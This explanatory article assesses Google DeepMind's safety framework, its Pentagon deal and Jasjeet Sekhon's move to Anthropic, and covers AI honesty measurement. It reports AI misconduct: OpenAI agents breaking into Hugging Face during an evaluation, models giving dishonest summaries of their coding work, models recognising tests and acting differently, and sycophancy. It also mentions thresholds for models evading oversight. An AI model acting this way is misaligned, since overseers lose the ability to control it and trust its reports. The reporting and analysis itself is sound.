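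If tests suggested that a model was close to being able to help a small, poorly funded group make a biological weapon, the model would cross the alert threshold. DeepMind could then prepare filters and user checks before a later model reached the critical level. For models that can speed up AI research, the review also covers risky uses inside Google.

Version 3.1 added lower thresholds for significant but less severe risks. One applies if a model can understand its situation and avoid oversight well enough that DeepMind "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control.

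Reaching a threshold triggers a review, but the result depends heavily on DeepMind's judgement. The company has not published a number for acceptable risk, and it may take other companies' models into account. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, DeepMind may decide that its own release adds little danger. That reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every lab followed it, the least careful lab would set the standard for all of them.

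The framework's section on governance is one paragraph long and names no person or committee. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new version an improvement but described this section as "thin". The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, can stop a release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI has a related problem, because its leaders can overrule its safety advisory group. All three labs have also weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models become too dangerous.

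### Late and thin safety reports

A framework is more useful to outsiders if the lab reports what its tests found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) described this as a breach of promises Google made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google later published a six-page summary. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the summary's information on safety testing "meager".

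Google told Fortune that any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a longer technical report when the final version became fully available. Part of the dispute was therefore about when a model counts as released. Google's response did not satisfy sixty British lawmakers, who signed an open letter in August accusing DeepMind of violating the summit commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google had also given the British government's AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it.

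DeepMind's reporting then improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, the same month as the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) stated that it gave more essential information than earlier cards. But the company gave only a short summary of its safety tests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a month before Sekhon's appointment, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The model had reached several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Without details of the tests, readers could not judge how close the new model was to the critical levels.

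### The Pentagon agreement

On 27 April 2026, less than six weeks after Sekhon's statement, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini for classified work. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract (*Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work*, 2026). The new terms allow use for "any lawful government purpose".

The agreement states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that experts consider this wording unenforceable. Some lawful uses could also amount to mass surveillance, because American officials may legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, reads the agreement as requiring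 Google to remove any safeguard in Gemini that blocks something lawful the government wants to do.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon appears to be stricter than Google's. After public criticism, OpenAI amended it to rule out domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data, The Information reported. OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. But less of OpenAI's contract is public, and Bullock warned that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

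Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Google responded that it remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human ...". The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reported that Google also said it was proud to support national security alongside other AI companies. In February, Google had left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The review process can evidently stop a specific weapons project, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose model on a classified network, where Google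 may never learn what the model is used for.

Google's earlier promises were firmer. In 2018, after protests over a contract to analyse drone footage, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg signed a separate pledge that year not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google removed its own pledge from its AI principles in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

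Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher and a main contributor to the 2025 plan, resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes drafting 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules and sending them to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal, but Turner received no assessment before Google signed. This is only Turner's account, and he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about.

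About 600 employees also objected, signing a letter against such a deal, and several people publicly attributed their resignations to it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. A DeepMind researcher told Transformer, in *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, that senior managers had repeatedly assured staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon. Many employees learned of the agreement from news stories.

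The agreement does not settle the question of safety, because a lab could sell AI to an army and still keep AGI under control. But it tested whether DeepMind would keep its commitments under pressure, and DeepMind did not. The obligation to remove safeguards on request also conflicts with the plan's approach to misuse, which depends on the developer controlling access to dangerous abilities.

### Control by Alphabet

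DeepMind cannot legally refuse its owner. According to Turner, Hassabis once tried to give the lab a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board, but Pichai rejected the idea. Hassabis then relied on mutual trust and on having a say in Google's decisions. Turner points out that Hassabis had a say in Google's negotiations with the Pentagon, but the agreement contained no binding limits on weapons or surveillance.

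Since the August reorganisation, the head of DeepMind has reported directly to Pichai. Google has promised the lab autonomy in research, but this does not include a right to delay a product or refuse a customer. Some staff have sought influence in other ways. In May, British employees began trying to form a union, which Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, described as potentially the first at a frontier lab. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through the British conciliation service instead.

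OpenAI and Anthropic are under commercial pressure too. In June, Kahn expected both to go public within months, and neither has a search business to support it. The index's experts still graded both higher than Google DeepMind for governance, though OpenAI's lead is small. That grade covers whistleblower protection and whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit.

### Failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

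In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Limiting what a model can access is central to DeepMind's second line of defence. It is unknown whether DeepMind's safeguards would have prevented such a break-in.

The Future of Life Institute also found weaknesses in how both rivals manage risk. It urged OpenAI to assess the dangers of using a new model inside the company before staff use it widely. It advised Anthropic to treat preventing dangerous behaviour as seriously as detecting it, and advised both Anthropic and DeepMind to replace their qualitative risk thresholds with measurable ones.

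The military used Anthropic's models in war despite the company's stand against the Pentagon's terms. The index's experts criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

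### The claim in March and in December 2026

If Sekhon meant that DeepMind had more of the resources a careful lab would need, the evidence in March supported him. DeepMind had Alphabet's profits, its own chips and an established group of safety researchers. There was much less reason to expect it to be more careful than its rivals. It had scored below both rivals in the latest index, Google had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier, and DeepMind was still publishing little detail about its safety tests. Anthropic had the better record on governance and disclosure.

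By December, the case for ranking DeepMind above OpenAI was stronger. Losing control of agents that then break into another company's systems is a more direct failure of AI safety than publishing a short report or signing a permissive contract. The index's experts could not consider this because they received their evidence in June.

The case for ranking DeepMind above Anthropic had weakened. Anthropic kept its two limits on military use at considerable commercial risk, while Google accepted wording that experts consider unenforceable and lost at least one of its safety researchers as a result. Anthropic's D+ for existential safety is good reason to doubt that it could control much more capable models, but DeepMind's grade was lower. On the public evidence, DeepMind was probably not the lab best placed to develop AGI safely in December 2026. Alphabet's resources would matter more if DeepMind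 had an enforceable right to delay a release or refuse a contract, but it does not appear to have one.

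## The move to Anthropic in November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Sekhon announced on X that he had left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He said that in his new work he wants Claude to practise epistemic rigour and keep to it, which means taking care over what to believe and how strongly. 财联社 reported that an Anthropic spokesperson had confirmed the hire.

Chinese news services translated the sentence, so his exact English wording is uncertain. The Chinese term, 认知严谨性, could also mean cognitive or intellectual rigour. 财联社 wrote that he would join Anthropic, while 界面新闻 wrote that he had already joined and was working on Claude.

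Sekhon's title, team, pay and reasons for leaving are not public. His sentence is about how a model behaves, not what a company should do, so the job is probably closer to his years as a chief scientist than to his strategy post. But a senior manager could use the same words to describe a department's goal. DeepMind does not appear to have named a successor.

It is also unclear whether he remains on Bridgewater's board. If he does, he helps oversee a customer of his new employer, since Bridgewater's AIA Labs has bought language models from Anthropic.

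### What epistemic rigour could mean for a language model

The term has no settled meaning in AI research. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, written at Google DeepMind, Nguyen uses it to mean establishing a scientific understanding of AI, which is a task for researchers. Sekhon applied it to the model's own conduct, where it would plausibly cover calibrated confidence, admitting ignorance, resisting pressure to agree and following evidence.

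Calibration matters in conversation as well as in forecasting. Models seldom give percentages in conversation, so their wording has to show how confident they are. A model that writes "certainly" about one claim and "probably" about another that is equally doubtful misleads its users, even if most of its answers are correct.

Whether a model admits ignorance depends partly on how its developers score it. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns

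p − c(1 − p)

points on average. This is better than nothing only if p is greater than c ÷ (1 + c). With no penalty for errors, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 3 points, only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while another declines 30, gets 65 right and makes five mistakes. The first wins by 70 points to 65 if errors carry no penalty, but the second wins by 60 to 40 if each error loses a point. A developer who rewards only correct answers therefore trains the model to guess rather than decline.

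Resisting pressure and following evidence can look like opposite demands, because one requires a model to keep its view and the other to change it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, reconciles them:

new odds that the answer is right = old odds × (probability of the objection if the answer is right ÷ probability of the objection if it is wrong).

If a model is 90 percent sure of an answer, the odds are 9 to 1 in the answer's favour. If a user replies "I don't think so" and would be equally likely to say that whether the answer was right or wrong, the objection carries no information and the model should stay at 90 percent. If the user objects four times as often to wrong answers as to right ones, the odds fall to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent, so the model should still prefer its answer, but less confidently. How annoyed the user sounds matters only if annoyance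 is a sign that the answer is wrong.

Sycophancy is giving in to users for the sake of agreement. A simple test is to have a user dispute a correct answer without offering an argument and count how often the model changes it. Researchers also need the reverse test, in which the user disputes a wrong answer with a good argument, because a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on the first test.

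### How Anthropic measures honesty and judgement

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, risks and behaviour. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists truthfulness, calibration and non-deception among the properties Anthropic counts as honesty. Non-deception means avoiding misleading framing and omissions as well as false statements.

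Anthropic tested that model for hallucinations, which are made-up claims. Some are about the world, and others are about the input, such as a description of a document that nobody attached. The tests also covered how the model handled false premises in questions and pressure to give in. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a figure from a later card showing that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A dishonest summary might state that a program works when its tests have failed. If a programmer relied on 22 of Fable 5's summaries a day, about one would be dishonest. Sonnet 4.6 is an older model from a less capable line, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better honesty training.

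Reducing one fault can also produce another. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 flattered users and hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, apparently meaning replies too discouraging to be useful.

Anthropic released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, a week before Sekhon's announcement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Their system card contains a good example of weak epistemic rigour in a very capable model, from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 for difficult technical projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings.

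Participants had 16 hours. In the virus project, 13 of 16 thought they could not have finished in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in a project on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", overestimating how original small variations on existing work were.

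This test had few participants and measured biological risk rather than honesty, and it produced no calibration score. It still revealed a problem that a quiz with known answers would miss. Only an expert can judge whether a proposed experiment is new, and even experts may disagree, so developers have much less reliable feedback for training this kind of judgement than for facts anyone can look up, such as a country's capital.

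Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic examined this when it audited Mythos 5.2's behaviour. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

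As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The size of the effect could matter a great deal. Suppose a test finds that a model is dishonest in 5 percent of cases, but the model recognised 43 percent of the cases as tests and was honest in all of those. Its rate in the remaining cases would then be

5% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 8.8%.

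Anthropic wants Claude to act consistently whether or not it thinks anyone is testing it, and says so in its constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. The 43 percent figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 often fails to do this.

### The connection with Sekhon's earlier research

The missing estimate is a treatment effect, the subject of much of Sekhon's academic research. The treatment is the model's belief that it faces a test, and the outcome is its honesty. Researchers can give the same model the same task with and without signs of a test, and so come close to observing both outcomes, which they can never do with people. It is hard, however, to change the signs without changing the task.

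His work at AIA Labs is also relevant. The AIA Forecaster had to correct a language model that hedged too much, and its developers checked whether apparently good forecasts came from leaked answers. This background would make him a natural choice to improve how Claude handles uncertainty, but that connection is an inference. Neither the reported text of Sekhon's post nor Anthropic's confirmation mentions his research, and no source shows that he is working on calibration or on tests that models recognise.

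### Other departures from DeepMind

Sekhon left at the end of a year in which DeepMind lost several of its best-known researchers, including two who announced their departures within 48 hours of each other in June.

| Person | Known for | Destination | Reason given publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer | Helping lead Gemini | OpenAI | None by 23 June |
| John Jumper | Leading AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Anthropic | None by 23 June |
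| Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | Work on AlphaFold | Anthropic | None reported |
| Jasjeet Sekhon | Strategy | Anthropic | None reported, apart from the aim of his new work |

Alphabet's shares fell more than 5 percent on the Monday after the first two announcements, a drop Kahn attributed to the departures. Google had brought Shazeer back in 2024 through a deal in which it reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, the start-up he had co-founded. Other prominent people left to start companies. David Silver, a leading expert on training AI by trial and error, founded Ineffable Intelligence, and Jeff Dean left Google in August.

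Anthropic was also hiring from other companies and other parts of Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team in May (Axios, *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Udinmwen reported in *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had hired Google's head of data centre design. Problems at DeepMind therefore cannot fully explain Anthropic's appeal.

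### What the staffing data show

Moves by famous people are a poor guide to how many people are moving overall. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), published on 27 August, gives the best available figures, which come from Zeki, a British data company. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, so it may have missed people who share little about their work online.

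Anthropic was the most common destination for people in these roles who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of those who left, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta, 14 percent to OpenAI and 40 percent elsewhere.

DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost, but its ratio of hires to departures among researchers and engineers fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. DeepMind's figures cover different periods from the others, so they are not directly comparable.

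A fast-growing company will have a high ratio of hires to departures even if its staff are no more loyal. Suppose two labs each start the year with 100 people and lose 10. If one grows by 150 percent, it has to hire 160 people, or 16 for each departure. If the other grows by 20 percent, it hires 30, or 3 for each departure. Anthropic has grown much faster than DeepMind since 2022, so much of the difference between their ratios reflects growth.

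The rivals' growth rates also look more dramatic because they started smaller. At Anthropic's yearly rate of 152 percent, a lab of 200 people would add 304, while at DeepMind's rate of 27 percent, a lab of 2,000 would add 540. The fall in DeepMind's ratio from 12:1 to 2:1 avoids this problem because it compares the lab with its own past. It is good evidence that DeepMind's position weakened, though either slower hiring or more resignations would lower the ratio.

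DeepMind's position weakened most in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where its share of research and engineering hires fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Mistral AI and Anthropic gained the most from the decline.

Zeki also found that specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2 percent of leavers and 15.6 percent of joiners. Nolan called this a net loss, but if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, it gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. Only their share of the workforce appears to have fallen. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science.

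None of this measures moves like Sekhon's. Zeki left out managers and executives, and it compiled its data about three months before he left.

### The ratio of 11 to 1

The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reported in 2026 that engineers were leaving DeepMind for Anthropic "at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1", crediting only "industry analyses". The figure most likely comes from a 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which Fortune (2025) covered on 3 June. If so, it was at least a year old when Jumper left and does not cover departures in 2026.

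The ratio compares moves from DeepMind to Anthropic with moves in the other direction. It does not mean that 11 of every 12 people who leave DeepMind go to Anthropic, which would contradict Zeki's 25 percent. The ratio also depends on the sizes of the labs. If one lab has 2,000 engineers, the other has 400, and 2 percent of each move to the other lab in a year, the larger lab loses 40 people and the smaller loses eight, a ratio of 5 to 1 without any difference in preference.

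Some people moved the other way, from Anthropic to DeepMind, including the physicist who wrote *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), who resigned in September 2025 and took a week's break before starting the new job. Zeki's figures are more recent and have a published method, so they are the better guide to 2026.

### Explanations for the departures

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: large cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, frustration over Google's place in the AI race, and low morale.

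Shares are an obvious attraction because staff who receive them before a company lists on a stock exchange can gain a great deal if the price rises, and can sell them more easily after the listing. In July, Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Anthropic was valued at nearly $1 trillion and planned to list that year. Google had responded to rivals' offers by giving some researchers options they could exercise sooner than usual. Kahn nevertheless doubted that money explained the June departures. Shazeer was probably very rich already, and Kahn, who had interviewed Jumper many times, did not think money was Jumper's main motive.

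Sekhon's terms at Anthropic are not public, so there is no direct evidence that he moved for shares. Companies usually release share awards over several years, so an executive who leaves after eight months often gives up most of them, though the new employer may make up the loss.

There is better evidence that the scientists left because DeepMind's research had changed. The lab had reorganised itself around improving and selling Gemini, and in 2025 it introduced a six-month delay on publishing some sensitive papers. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined an AI research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. DeepMind said when it introduced the delay that it remained committed to publishing. The main AlphaFold paper has 29 named authors, 13 of whom have left, and the Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other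 projects over the previous year.

Anthropic was expanding in biology. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten employees, for $400 million in stock. Kahn thought Jumper would have left only for a better scientific opportunity. That is the most plausible explanation for why the AlphaFold researchers moved, though it is based on their work and Kahn's opinion, not on their own accounts.

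Nicholas Carlini's earlier departure for Anthropic, in March 2025, is better documented. Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI systems, published his reasons when he left in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). He recalled Google Brain in 2018 as by far the best place for open research and described its later merger into DeepMind as the most important change. Fortune reported in 2025 that Anthropic's staff valued its intellectual debate and the autonomy it gave researchers.

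Sekhon could not have felt the same disappointment, because he joined DeepMind in 2026, after the turn to products and the new publication rules. He may still have preferred research to strategy. His account of the new job supports this more than any other motive, since he described improving a model and did not mention pay or Google.

Google's delays are a plausible reason for people who build models to leave. Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and current and former staff told Kahn that the company was bureaucratic. Employees and executives had also complained that DeepMind lacked a clear answer to rivals' coding tools, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. A strategy chief would have known about these problems, but no source reports that Sekhon left because of them.

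One possible reason specific to Sekhon is the August reorganisation. Hassabis had hired him as a partner on strategy, then gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind 103 days before Sekhon announced his exit. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic having made him an attractive offer that autumn. He may also have changed his mind about which lab was best placed to develop AGI safely, though the news reports of his post do not mention safety or any change of view.

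Google has publicly disputed little of this. When Jumper left, a DeepMind spokesperson thanked him for his "significant contributions" and wished him well, Singh reported for Reuters in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment on Zeki's findings. The reports of Sekhon's departure include Anthropic's confirmation but no statement from Google.
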